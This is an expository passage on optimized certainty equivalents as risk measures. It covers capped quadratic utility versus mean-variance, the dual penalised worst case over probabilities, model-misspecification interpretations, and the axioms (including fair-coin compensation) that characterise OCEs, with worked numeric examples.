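This utility gave the ticket an OCE of 37.5 in earlier sections. The table compares it with mean-variance for tickets with an even chance of paying 0 or a prize, with κ = 0.005.

| Prize | Mean | Mean-variance | OCE with capped utility | Best offset with capped utility |
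|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 50 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 300 | 150 | 37.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 400 | 200 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 500 | 250 | −62.5 | 50 | 100 |

The capped OCE equals mean-variance exactly when the payoff never exceeds its mean by more than 1/(2κ). If this condition holds, the offset η = E[X] leaves no remainder X − η beyond the peak of u. The average slope of u at the remainders is then 1 − 2κE[X − E[X]] = 1, so this offset is optimal and the total is E[X] − κVar(X). If the condition fails, the same offset already gives a larger total than mean-variance, because the capped utility is higher than the uncapped quadratic at some remainders. Large losses do not affect the condition, since the two functions are equal below the peak.

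The earlier payoff, a 1 per cent chance of winning 10,000, violates the condition by a wide margin. Its mean-variance value is −4,850, while its capped OCE is 0.505.

Both Wang and colleagues and *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* list the capped utility next to the formula E[X] − κVar(X) without stating the condition. The omission affects one of Wang and colleagues' experiments. In their test game, a player first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then takes either a sure 0.5 or a 3/4 chance of 1.5. For κ = 2, they report 0.5 as the best result for players whose second choice ignores the first reward, which is the mean-variance value of always taking the sure amount. Under the capped utility, always gambling has an OCE of 0.75, but its mean-variance value is only 0.28. The best strategy, which gambles only after receiving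 0, has a value of 0.82 under both criteria. It therefore beats the best strategy that ignores the first reward by 0.32 under mean-variance but by only 0.07 under the OCE.

The capped OCE also arises from the mean-variance criterion if the holder can throw away part of the payoff before the criterion applies. The holder of the ticket with a prize of 400 would discard 200 after a win, which leaves a payoff of 0 or 200 with a value of 50. For any offset, the holder does best to discard whatever lies beyond the peak of u, which has the same effect as capping u. The result is the monotone mean-variance preference, which Fabio Maccheroni and coauthors studied in 2009. *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation* (2019) connects this preference with Ben-Tal and Teboulle's OCE and concludes that investors can choose the right offset once at the start and then maximise the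 expected capped utility.

After the repair, a better payoff never has a lower value, but it may have the same value. For example, tickets with prizes of 200 and 500 both have an OCE of 50. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) proves that such ties are unavoidable under this preference, because extra money adds nothing once the payoff is past the cap. CVaR also produces ties, because its utility is flat for all gains. Exponential utility is never flat, so a payoff that is never lower than another and sometimes higher always has a higher value.

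### Payoffs with the same mean and variance

For a normally distributed payoff with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the entropic OCE is exactly μ − (β/2)σ², the same as mean-variance with κ = β/2. CVaR subtracts a multiple of σ instead of σ², and the multiple is 0.80 at τ = 0.5 and 2.06 at τ = 0.05. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, exponential utility with β = 0.02 gives 49, and CVaR at τ = 0.05 gives 29.4. When the mean is fixed, all these criteria give a higher value when σ is smaller, which is why Rockafellar and Uryasev could use the variance to check their method.

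They can disagree when payoffs are not normally distributed. The payoffs in the next table all have mean 50 and variance 2,500. The first has a small chance of a large gain, and the last has a small chance of a loss.

| Payoff | Mean-variance, κ = 0.005 | Exponential, β = 0.01 | CVaR, τ = 0.2 | Slopes ½ and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (probability 0.8) or 150 (0.2) | 37.5 | 40.40 | 25 | 37.5 |
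| 0 (0.5) or 100 (0.5) | 37.5 | 37.99 | 0 | 25 |
| 75 (0.8) or −50 (0.2) | 37.5 | 34.58 | −50 | 25 |

Mean-variance gives these payoffs the same value, and capping the utility makes no difference because none of them is more than 100 above its mean. Exponential utility gives the lowest value to the payoff with the rare loss. CVaR at τ = 0.2 also ranks that payoff lowest, by a much wider margin, because the loss fills the entire worst fifth of cases. The two-slope utility averages over the worst third, where the usual payment of 75 offsets the loss of 50, so it ranks that payoff level with the ticket.

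### Utilities that vary with the recovery level

All these cases apply one utility function to the whole payoff. A firm with debts may also care how much it could repay if it cannot repay everything. Plückebaum and Weber therefore assign a utility function to each recovery level, the fraction λ of the debt the firm has to cover. For assets A and debts L, they compute the risk of A − λL with each level's utility and take the highest result as the overall risk. The utilities for lower recovery levels are at least as strict as those for higher levels.

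Suppose a firm owns the ticket and 40 in cash, owes 60, and must meet a CVaR requirement at τ = 0.8 for the full debt and at τ = 0.1 for half of it. Subtracting the full debt leaves −20 or 80, with a CVaR of 17.5 at τ = 0.8. Subtracting half leaves 10 or 110, with a CVaR of 10 at τ = 0.1. Both CVaRs are positive, so the position is acceptable. If the firm had to meet the τ = 0.1 requirement for the full debt, it would fail, with a CVaR of −20.

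With CVaR at every level, the requirements guarantee a minimum probability of recovering each fraction of the debt. Other OCEs allow a freer choice of utility, but Plückebaum and Weber note that they need not provide such a guarantee.

### Formulas and limits

The table gives the solution for each utility and its value for the ticket that pays 0 or 100.

| Utility u(t) | OCE | Best offset η | Value for the ticket | Limit that gives the mean |
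|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | E[X] | any | 50 | always the mean |
| (1 − exp(−βt))/β | −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] | equal to the OCE | 28.31 (β = 0.02) | β → 0 |
| −(1/τ) max(−t, 0) | CVaR_τ(X) | τ-quantile | 0 (τ = 0.5), 37.5 (τ = 0.8) | τ → 1, with equality at 1 |
| γ₁t for gains, γ₂t for losses | γ₁E[X] + (1 − γ₁) CVaR_τ(X), with τ = (1 − γ₁)/(γ₂ − γ₁) | τ-quantile | 25 (slopes ½ and 2) | γ₁ → 1 or γ₂ → 1 |
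| t − κt² | E[X] − κVar(X) | E[X] | 37.5 (κ = 0.005) | κ → 0 |
| t − κt², constant beyond 1/(2κ) | E[X] − κVar(X) if X is never more than 1/(2κ) above its mean, otherwise higher | E[X] under the same condition, otherwise lower | 37.5 (κ = 0.005) | κ → 0 |

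## The dual form: a penalised worst case over probabilities

So far, every expected value has used one probability distribution, P, and the caution has come from the utility function. The OCE can also be computed by counting money at face value and changing the probabilities instead. For the ticket that pays 0 or 100 with equal chances, we make 0 more likely, compute the expected payoff under the new probabilities, and add a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The OCE is the lowest total over all changes of probabilities.

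### Densities and φ-divergence

Let Q be a second probability distribution over the same outcomes. Its density relative to P, written dQ/dP, is the factor by which Q multiplies each probability. If P gives the outcomes 0 and 100 a probability of 0.5 each, and Q gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the density is 1.5 at 0 and 0.5 at 100. The average of the density under P is always 1, because the probabilities under Q must sum to 1. Q cannot give a positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P, since no factor turns zero into a positive number.

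A φ-divergence measures how far Q lies from P. It takes a convex function φ that is never negative and has φ(1) = 0, and averages it over the density:

D_φ(Q‖P) = E[φ(dQ/dP)],

where E is still the expected value under P. The divergence is 0 when Q equals P. Swapping P and Q usually changes it, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With φ(z) = (z − 1)²/2, the Q above has a divergence of 0.125. With φ(z) = z log z − z + 1, which gives the relative entropy (also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence), it has 0.131.

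*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) uses a narrower definition, which requires φ to be strictly convex, so that only P itself has a divergence of 0. The OCE needs the wider definition because, for CVaR, many distributions have a penalty of 0.

### The dual formula

The function φ comes from the utility function:

φ(z) = sup over t of { u(t) − zt }.

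This is the largest height by which the graph of u rises above the line of slope z through the origin. If u is normalised, φ(1) is 0 because u(t) ≤ t, and φ is never negative because t = 0 always gives 0. If u is also nondecreasing, φ(z) is infinite for every negative z, which keeps the density from going below zero. This link between utilities and divergences is the transform of the 1987 paper. The result is

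OCE_u(X) = inf over Q of { E_Q[X] + E[φ(dQ/dP)] },

where E_Q is the expected value under Q. For the capped quadratic utility with κ = 0.005, the penalty function is φ(z) = (z − 1)²/0.02, and the ticket gives these totals.

| Probability of 0 under Q | Expected payoff under Q | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
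| 0.8 | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The lowest total is 37.5, which equals the OCE we found earlier by searching over offsets. The top row is the case Q = P, which has no penalty and gives the mean, so the infimum can never exceed the mean. This is a third proof that OCE_u(X) ≤ E[X].

### Why the two calculations agree

The definition of φ implies that u(t) ≤ zt + φ(z) for every t and every z. Put the remainder X − η in place of t and the density in place of z, take the average under P, and add η:

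η + E[u(X − η)] ≤ η + E_Q[X − η] + E[φ(dQ/dP)] = E_Q[X] + E[φ(dQ/dP)].

The offset cancels because Q is a probability distribution. Each offset therefore gives a lower bound on the dual value, and each Q gives an upper bound on the OCE. For the ticket, using the offset 25 and the distribution with probability 0.7 on the outcome 0 shows that the OCE is between 34.375 and 38.

It remains to show that the bounds meet. Suppose X has finitely many outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ under P, and let zᵢ be the density of Q at xᵢ. The task is to minimise

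Σ pᵢ (zᵢxᵢ + φ(zᵢ)) subject to Σ pᵢzᵢ = 1.

The Lagrangean attaches a multiplier η to the constraint by adding η(1 − Σ pᵢzᵢ). After rearranging, it reads

η + Σ pᵢ { zᵢ(xᵢ − η) + φ(zᵢ) }.

Each zᵢ now appears in only one term, so one can minimise the terms separately. For a closed concave u, the infimum over z of zt + φ(z) is u(t) again. The minimum of the Lagrangean is therefore η + Σ pᵢu(xᵢ − η), which is the total for the offset η in the original formula. The offset is the multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities under Q sum to 1.

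At the best offset, the slopes of u at the remainders average 1. (At a kink, one picks a suitable number between the two slopes.) Setting zᵢ equal to the slope at xᵢ − η therefore gives a valid density. When z is the slope of u at t, the inequality u(t) ≤ zt + φ(z) becomes an equality, so this Q has exactly the same total as the best offset. Hence the supremum and the infimum are equal, and the worst-case density is the marginal utility of the remainder:

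dQ/dP = u′(X − η).

Under the quadratic utility, the ticket's best offset is 50, which leaves remainders of −50 and 50. The utility's slopes at these remainders are 1.5 and 0.5, which are the density values of the distribution in the row with total 37.5.

Without the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, there is no multiplier, and the minimum is the expected utility E[u(X)]. For the ticket, this minimum is 25. It is reached with a factor of 1 on the outcome 0 and a factor of 0 on the outcome 100, so the "probabilities" sum to ½. In statistics, *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) uses the same device in the opposite direction, to compute a divergence. There too, requiring the total probability to be 1 introduces a free constant.

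Ben-Tal and Teboulle's 2007 theorem covers bounded payoffs and nondecreasing utilities with slopes on both sides of 1. *Cash-invariant hull representation of divergence preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2026) proves the formula for every closed convex φ and every payoff, bounded or not, for which at least one offset gives a finite expected utility. The formula can fail without that condition. In the earlier example of a normally distributed payoff with mean 50 and a utility of −∞ for losses, the OCE is −∞, but the dual formula gives 50.

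Even when the formula holds, an unbounded payoff may have no worst-case Q. Černý and colleagues construct a payoff whose lower tail is so heavy that raising the offset even slightly above its best value makes expected utility −∞. At the best offset, the slopes average less than 1, so they do not form a density. The infimum still equals the OCE, because lowering the payoff slightly in some bad cases is enough to raise the average slope to 1.

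*Multivariate Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Measures and their Numerical Computation* (2022) gives a dual of the same form for several payoffs at once, with one offset and one distribution for each payoff.

### The penalty in each case

For exponential utility, the supremum in the definition of φ is attained at t = −(log z)/β, which gives φ(z) = (z log z − z + 1)/β. The average of −z + 1 is 0, so the penalty is the relative entropy divided by β. With β = 0.02, the worst-case Q puts probability 0.881 on the outcome 0 and 0.119 on the outcome 100. The expected payoff under Q is 11.92. The relative entropy is 0.328, and the penalty is 50 times that, or 16.39. The sum is 11.92 + 16.39 = 28.31, as before.

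The CVaR utility has slope 1/τ for losses and 0 for gains. Its φ(z) is 0 when z lies between 0 and 1/τ, and infinite otherwise. CVaR is therefore the lowest expected payoff under any Q that makes no outcome more than 1/τ times as likely as under P. At τ = 0.8 the cap is 1.25, so the outcome 0 has probability at most 0.625, and CVaR is 37.5. At τ = 0.05, Q may multiply a probability by up to 20, which is enough to make the ticket's loss certain.

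The next table includes the two-slope utility, for which φ is 0 between the two slopes, and a logarithmic utility, u(t) = b log(1 + t/b). The logarithmic utility matches the Burg entropy, which is the relative entropy with P and Q swapped. *General risk measures for robust machine learning* (2019) lists common divergences with their transforms, which give the matching utilities. The J-divergence, with φ(z) = (z − 1) log z, has no convenient utility because its transform has no closed form.

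| Utility | φ(z) | Probability of 0 under the worst-case Q | Expected payoff + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 at z = 1, otherwise ∞ | 0.5 | 50 + 0 = 50 |
| Exponential, β = 0.02 | (z log z − z + 1)/β | 0.881 | 11.92 + 16.39 = 28.31 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.8 | 0 for 0 ≤ z ≤ 1/τ, otherwise ∞ | 0.625 | 37.5 + 0 = 37.5 |
| Slopes ½ and 2 | 0 for ½ ≤ z ≤ 2, otherwise ∞ | 0.75 | 25 + 0 = 25 |
| Quadratic, κ = 0.005 | (z − 1)²/(4κ) | 0.75 | 25 + 12.5 = 37.5 |
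| Logarithmic, b = 100 | b(z − 1 − log z) | 0.707 | 29.29 + 9.41 = 38.70 |

CVaR and the quadratic utility give the ticket the same value with different distributions, since only the quadratic utility adds a penalty.

The quadratic row holds for the ticket whether or not the utility is capped, but the two versions treat negative z differently. Under the uncapped function t − κt², φ(z) is (z − 1)²/(4κ) for negative z too, so the density can be negative. For a ticket that pays 0 or 400, the minimum has a density of 3 at 0 and −1 at 400, which gives "probabilities" of 1.5 and −0.5. The expected payoff is −200 and the penalty is 200, so the total is 0, the mean-variance value. Raising a payoff that has a negative weight lowers the total, so mean-variance can rank more money below less. Capping the utility makes φ infinite for negative z. The worst Q then puts all its probability on the outcome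 0, so the expected payoff is 0, the penalty is 50, and the value is 50.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, show how much this matters to an investor. In their example, a safe asset returns what one puts in, and a risky asset returns between 0.97 and 1.05 per unit, depending on which of five states occurs. A mean-variance investor with κ = 5 borrows to put 2.08 times their wealth into the risky asset. If its return in the best state rises from 1.05 to 3, the same investor cuts the holding to 0.06 times their wealth. An investor who minimises only over genuine probabilities holds 1.84 times their wealth whether the best return is 1.10 or 3, because the worst-case Q gives the best state a probability of zero, so a higher return there has no effect.

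### The penalty as a betting profit

The penalty is an amount of money. Černý and colleagues prove that if a bookmaker sells every payoff at its expected value under Q, the penalty for Q is the largest OCE a customer can obtain from bets with a total price of zero.

If the bookmaker's odds put 0.75 on the outcome 0, the ticket costs 25. A customer with the quadratic utility values it at 37.5 and gains 12.5 by borrowing the price and buying one. This equals the penalty in the table, so no other bet at these odds does better. A customer who uses CVaR at τ = 0.8 gains nothing from odds of 0.6 on the outcome 0, which are within the cap. At 0.7 the ticket costs 30 and is worth 37.5 to them. Because CVaR grows in proportion to the stake, they gain 7.5 on every ticket, so their total gain has no limit and the penalty is infinite. For a risk-neutral customer, any odds other than P offer an unlimited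 gain.

### Equality with the mean

For u(t) = t, the definition gives φ(z) = sup over t of (1 − z)t. This is 0 if z = 1 and infinite otherwise, because t can be any real number. The penalty is therefore infinite for any probability measure whose density with respect to P differs from 1 on an event of positive probability. Only P remains, so the OCE is E[X].

The dual also shows why the optimised certainty equivalent equals the mean when u(t) = t for all gains or for all losses. If u(t) = t for all gains, φ(z) is infinite for every z below 1, as found earlier, so the density must be at least 1 everywhere. Since the density averages 1, it must equal 1 with probability 1, which makes Q the same as P. If u(t) = t for all losses, φ(z) is infinite for every z above 1, so the density must be at most 1 everywhere and again must equal 1 with probability 1.

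If the utility multiplies losses by 1,000 and counts gains at face value, φ(z) is 0 for every z from 1 to 1,000. Making the ticket's outcome 0 far more likely under Q therefore has no penalty in itself. But it requires lowering the probability of the outcome 100, and any reduction there has an infinite penalty. Q must therefore keep the original probabilities, so the heavy weight on losses has no effect.

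Ben-Tal and Teboulle's theorem assumes that φ is finite at some z below 1 and at some z above 1. Apart from the scale of u, the utilities this assumption excludes are exactly those that give the mean for every bounded payoff. Černý and colleagues treat these utilities separately and give the mean as the answer.

For other utilities, the OCE can still equal the mean for payoffs with a narrow enough range. An example is the earlier utility with slope 1 between −c and c, slope 2 below and slope 0 above. Its penalty function is φ(z) = c·|z − 1| for z from 0 to 2, which has a kink at z = 1. Moving a probability s from the ticket's prize to the outcome 0 lowers the expected payoff by 100s and adds a penalty of 2cs. If c is at least 50, no move lowers the sum of expected payoff and penalty. If c is smaller, the sum is lowest when all the probability is on the outcome 0. So the OCE is min(c, 50),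 as before.

Under the quadratic utility, φ is smooth at 1, so moving a small amount of probability adds almost no penalty. Moving one percentage point of probability to the outcome 0 lowers the ticket's expected payoff by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.02. For any payoff that is not constant, some small move of probability lowers the total, so the OCE is strictly below the mean.

### Caution about a wrong model

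The dual formula suggests a different reason for valuing the ticket below 50. P may be an estimate, and a cautious person may want a value that allows for error in it. Robust optimisation rests on this idea, and its distributionally robust branch chooses the decision that does best under the least favourable distribution in some set. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Programming* (Shapiro, 2017), for example, uses a set of distributions that are in some sense close to a reference distribution. CVaR is a worst case of this kind, taken over all Q whose density is at most 1/τ.

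Most OCEs use a penalty instead of a fixed set of distributions, and this can change the value a great deal. If every Q with a relative entropy of at most 0.328 is allowed without penalty, the worst-case Q is the same as in the exponential case, with probability 0.881 on the outcome 0, but the ticket's value is 11.92 instead of 28.31. With a fixed set, multiplying the prize by ten multiplies the value by ten and does not change the worst-case Q. With the entropy penalty and β = 0.02, the worst-case probability of the outcome 0 rises with the prize, from 0.505 for a prize of 1 to 0.55 for a prize of 10 and practically 1 for a prize of 1,000.

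In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a penalised worst case as a criterion for choice by people who have a best guess P but do not fully trust it. The criterion is the lowest value, over all Q, of expected utility under Q plus θ times the relative entropy of Q with respect to P. A larger θ means more trust in P. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes it as a game in which Nature picks the distribution after the person has chosen, and is penalised for moving away from P. If utility is linear in money and θ = 1/β, the criterion is the OCE for exponential utility.

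Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, axiomatised a much wider class, in which people rank options by the lowest value of E_Q[v(X)] + c(Q) over probabilities Q. The utility v expresses their attitude to risk, and the index c expresses their attitude to ambiguity, which means not knowing the probabilities. When c is a φ-divergence from a fixed P, the result is a divergence preference. An OCE is a divergence preference in which v is linear and the OCE's own concave utility u determines the penalty c.

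An OCE starts from a single P, but sometimes several models are plausible. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues propose a criterion that takes the least favourable of them and also allows for the possibility that all are wrong. Suppose the ticket's chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.5. Someone who trusts that range and considers only the worst case would value the ticket at 40. Allowing for the range to be wrong, through an entropy penalty with θ = 50, lowers the value to 21.22. If the index for misspecification is infinite away from the stated models, this extra caution disappears, just as the OCE reduces to the mean when φ is infinite away from 1.

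### The same value from two motives

The worst-case Q depends on the payoff being evaluated, so it describes where that payoff is vulnerable, not what a cautious person believes. Under exponential utility with β = 0.02, the worst-case probability that the ticket pays 0 is 0.881. For a second ticket that pays 100 exactly when the first pays nothing, the worst case puts 0.881 on the opposite event. One person cannot hold both beliefs about the same coin. A person who holds both tickets has a sure 100, and the minimising Q is then P itself.

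The value also does not show why the person is cautious. Strzalecki compares two decision makers, described here with numbers rescaled to fit the ticket. One trusts P completely and has exponential utility with β = 0.02. The other has linear utility, doubts P and uses the entropy penalty with θ = 50. Both value the ticket at 28.31 and rank every payoff in the same way, so we cannot distinguish them by their choices among such payoffs.

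Knowing where the chances come from can distinguish the two people. Daniel Ellsberg's experiment uses two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on the urn with known contents. Suppose a red ball pays 100 and a black ball nothing, and both people regard the colours as equally likely in the unknown urn. The person with exponential utility values both bets at 28.31. The person who doubts P has no reason to doubt the known urn, so they value that bet at 50 and the other at 28.31. They would pay up to 21.69 to switch from the unknown urn to the known one, while the person with exponential utility would pay nothing.

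A single OCE cannot distinguish the urns, because it depends only on the distribution of the payoff under P, which is the same for both. If the motive is doubt, applying one OCE to every payoff allows for as much doubt about a fair coin as about a forecast based on ten observations. The motive also affects how β should change over time. Someone who chose β = 0.02 because the data were scarce has reason to lower it as the data accumulate, and the OCE then rises towards the mean. Someone who chose it because losses hurt more than gains help has no such reason, even if they come to know P precisely.

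## The properties that make it a risk measure, and the axioms that single it out

For a regulator who uses an OCE to set capital, it matters how the required amount changes when a bank improves its position, enlarges it or combines it with another. Finance researchers have stated the answers they consider reasonable as axioms. Many rules besides OCEs satisfy the usual axioms, but a theorem from November 2026 shows that adding an axiom about coin tosses leaves only OCEs.

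### Convex and coherent risk measures

Let ρ(X) be the capital required for a position with payoff X. The rule ρ is a convex risk measure if it has three properties:

- Monotonicity: if Y pays at least as much as X in every case, then ρ(Y) ≤ ρ(X).
- Cash additivity: adding a sure amount m to a position lowers its requirement by m.
- Convexity: ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1.

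Convexity means that splitting money between two positions never requires more capital than the average of their requirements. Value at risk lacks this property. Suppose a lender has a 4 per cent chance of losing 100 because a borrower defaults. At the 5 per cent level, the value at risk is 0. If the lender instead splits the money equally between two such loans with independent defaults, the chance of at least one default is 7.84 per cent, and the value at risk rises to 50.

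A coherent risk measure is a convex one that also scales with the position, so that ρ(rX) = r · ρ(X) for every positive r. This property is positive homogeneity. Together with convexity it gives

ρ(X + Y) = 2ρ(½X + ½Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y),

so a merged bank never needs more capital than its two parts. *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* credits the coherent class to Artzner and colleagues in 1999, and the convex class to two papers of 2002, one by Föllmer and Schied and one by Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin.

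Not every convex risk measure is coherent. Under exponential utility with β = 0.02, the ticket that pays 0 or 100 has an OCE of 28.31. Two copies that win or lose together pay 0 or 200 and have an OCE of 33.75, so the second copy adds only 5.44. Homogeneity would require the OCE to double. A large holding may be more than proportionally dangerous, which is a reason to reject homogeneity. But a homogeneous rule gives the same answer in pounds and in pence, whereas under exponential utility β has to change with the unit.

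### Why the negative of an OCE is convex

Let ρ(X) = −OCE_u(X). Cash additivity follows from the free choice of the offset, as shown earlier. Monotonicity holds because u is nondecreasing. If Y is never below X, then E[u(Y − η)] ≥ E[u(X − η)] for every offset η, so taking the supremum over η gives OCE_u(Y) ≥ OCE_u(X), and therefore ρ(Y) ≤ ρ(X).

For convexity, let one person hold X with offset η₁ and another hold Y with offset η₂. A third person holds the mixture λX + (1 − λ)Y and chooses the same mixture of the two offsets, η = λη₁ + (1 − λ)η₂. The third person's remainder is then λ(X − η₁) + (1 − λ)(Y − η₂), and since u is concave,

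η + E[u(λX + (1 − λ)Y − η)] ≥ λ{η₁ + E[u(X − η₁)]} + (1 − λ){η₂ + E[u(Y − η₂)]}.

The left side is at most the OCE of the mixture. Taking the supremum over η₁ and η₂ on the right gives

OCE_u(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λ · OCE_u(X) + (1 − λ) · OCE_u(Y),

and reversing the signs gives convexity. For example, let Y be an independent ticket that pays 0 or 60. Under the quadratic utility with κ = 0.005 the two tickets have OCEs of 37.5 and 25.5, with best offsets 50 and 30. Half of each has an OCE of 35.75, with a best offset of 40, while the average of the two OCEs is only 31.5.

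Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, prove convexity for any rule that minimises, over an offset η, the expected value of a function jointly convex in the loss and η. This includes the variance, which is the smallest average of (X − η)² over all η. Adding cash does not change the variance, however, so it cannot serve as a capital requirement by itself. Mean-variance is convex and cash additive, but it is not a convex risk measure because it is not monotone.

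### Which OCEs are coherent

Ben-Tal and Teboulle settled this in 2007 for utilities that are finite everywhere and satisfy u(t) < t for every t other than 0. The OCE is then coherent exactly when u has two slopes:

u(t) = γ₁t for gains and γ₂t for losses, with 0 ≤ γ₁ < 1 < γ₂.

This is the family that gave a weighted average of the mean and CVaR.

To see why scaling forces this shape, write the offset for the payoff rX as η = rs. Then

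OCE_u(rX) = sup over s of { rs + E[u(r(X − s))] } = r · OCE_v(X), where v(t) = u(rt)/r.

Multiplying the payoff by r has the same effect on the OCE as rescaling the utility and then multiplying the resulting OCE by r. For exponential utility, the rescaled function is also exponential, with β replaced by rβ. A ticket with a prize of 1,000 at β = 0.02 therefore has an OCE of 34.66, ten times that of a ticket with a prize of 100 at β = 0.2.

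If the OCE is homogeneous, u and v(t) = u(rt)/r generate the same OCE for every r > 0. When u(t) < t for all t ≠ 0, u is the only normalised utility that generates its OCE, so v = u and therefore u(rt) = r · u(t). Setting t = 1 shows that u is a straight line for gains, with slope γ₁ = u(1), and setting t = −1 shows that it is a straight line for losses, with slope γ₂ = −u(−1). The condition u(t) < t gives γ₁ < 1 < γ₂, and γ₁ ≥ 0 because u is nondecreasing.

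Embrechts, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes risk, elicitability, and the Expected Shortfall*, derive the two slopes without assuming that u is unique. They let the scaling factor r shrink towards 0, which enlarges the graph of u around the origin until only its slopes on either side of 0 remain. If every rescaled utility generates the same OCE, so does this limit. When u is smooth at 0, both slopes are 1 and the limit is the line u(t) = t. A smooth normalised utility therefore gives a coherent OCE only if that OCE is the expected value.

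Blier-Wong and colleagues also allow u to be −∞ for losses. The coherent OCEs with nondecreasing utility are then all the mixtures

λE[X] + (1 − λ)CVaR_τ(X),

where τ = 0 stands for the worst outcome.

Many coherent risk measures do not have this form. Embrechts and colleagues give the example of the average of two CVaRs at different levels, which is coherent because both CVaRs are. It needs two offsets, one for each level, whereas an OCE has only one. The same problem arises without homogeneity. The average of any two OCEs is cash additive and convex, depends only on the distribution of the payoff, and never rewards extra variability. Averaging preserves all the usual axioms, so they cannot distinguish OCEs from averages of OCEs.

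### A coin toss and a side payment

Blier-Wong and colleagues introduce an axiom about two institutions that measure risk in the same way, for instance because a regulator prescribes the method. The regulator has to assign each institution one of two indivisible positions, X and Y. Giving the better position to either institution would be unfair, so the regulator tosses a fair coin. Before the toss, both institutions face the same distribution.

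The toss lowers the institutions' total OCE. Let X be the ticket and Y a payoff that is always 0, and let both institutions use the quadratic utility. Without the toss, the OCEs are 37.5 and 0. With the toss, each institution has a 1/4 chance of receiving 100, which has an OCE of 15.625, so the total is 31.25. The reduction of 6.25 is the "fairness premium". Only the measured value falls, because the combined payoff is still X + Y in every case.

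They can reduce the premium by agreeing before the toss that whoever receives the ticket pays an amount a to the other. With a = 25, each institution gets 25 if it does not receive the ticket, and −25 or 75 if it does. The mean is still 25, but the variance falls from 1,875 to 1,250 and the OCE rises to 18.75. Their combined OCE is again 37.5, so the premium has disappeared.

Fair-coin compensation requires this to be possible for every pair of bounded positions. Let V(X) be the sure amount that a rule assigns to X, and let B be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, independently of X and Y. The axiom states that

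sup over a of V(B(X − a) + (1 − B)(Y + a)) = ½V(X) + ½V(Y).

Every OCE satisfies it. For a payment a and an offset η, the total is

η + ½E[u(X − a − η)] + ½E[u(Y + a − η)].

Write s = η + a and r = η − a. Then η = ½s + ½r, and the total becomes

½{s + E[u(X − s)]} + ½{r + E[u(Y − r)]}.

Each pair (η, a) corresponds to exactly one pair (s, r), so one can choose s and r separately. The supremum over both is ½OCE_u(X) + ½OCE_u(Y).

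The best side payment is therefore half the difference between the two best offsets. For the ticket and the zero payoff, the best offsets are 50 and 0, so the best payment is 25. Without a payment, the institutions have to choose one offset before they know which position they will hold. The payment acts as a second offset that depends on the coin.

### The theorem

The theorem uses two axioms besides fair-coin compensation. Strong risk aversion requires that making a payoff more variable without changing its mean never raises its value. Normalisation requires that a sure amount c has the value c. Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that a rule for bounded payoffs satisfies all three axioms if and only if it is an OCE. The OCE's utility is concave with u(0) = 0 and u(t) ≤ t, but it need not be nondecreasing, so the class includes mean-variance. Adding monotonicity leaves exactly the OCEs with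 a nondecreasing utility.

None of the axioms follows from the others. Twice the mean fails only normalisation, mean-variance fails only monotonicity, and the rule χ, which subtracts a fixed amount for any shortfall, fails only strong risk aversion. The rule χ satisfies fair-coin compensation because the change of variables does not require u to be concave.

Cash additivity and convexity follow from the axioms, so they are not listed among them. To prove cash additivity, we apply fair-coin compensation to the pair X + c and −c, and to the pair X and 0. The sure amount c can be absorbed into the side payment, so both pairs offer the same choices and have the same supremum. Hence ½V(X + c) + ½V(−c) = ½V(X) + ½V(0), and normalisation gives V(X + c) = V(X) + c.

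Convexity follows from comparing a position that is half X and half Y with the coin toss between them. Averaging over the coin cancels the side payment and leaves ½X + ½Y, so the toss is a more variable version of the half-and-half position whatever the payment. Strong risk aversion then gives V(½X + ½Y) ≥ ½V(X) + ½V(Y), so the institutions would do at least as well by splitting the positions if they could. Under the quadratic utility, half the ticket is worth 21.875 to each institution, more than the 18.75 from the coin and the payment.

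The remaining step uses the dual form. Under a mild continuity condition, a cash-additive and convex rule that depends only on the distribution is a worst case over probabilities Q, with a penalty for moving away from P. The penalty could be almost any convex function of Q, but fair-coin compensation requires that if a coin selects one of two densities, the penalty for the result is the average of the two penalties. Such a penalty has the form E[φ(dQ/dP)] for a single function φ, so it is a φ-divergence, except that densities may be negative if u decreases somewhere. The transform of the previous section then converts φ into u.

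### Why an average of two CVaRs fails

Blier-Wong and colleagues give an example in which the average of two CVaRs breaks the axiom. One institution will have no loss, and the other will lose 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. With losses counted as positive, the CVaR of that loss is 5/3 over the worst half of cases and 2 over the worst quarter, so the average is 11/6. The institution with no loss pays an amount a to the other.

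| Side payment a | Premium, worst half | Premium, worst quarter | Premium, average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 5/6 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
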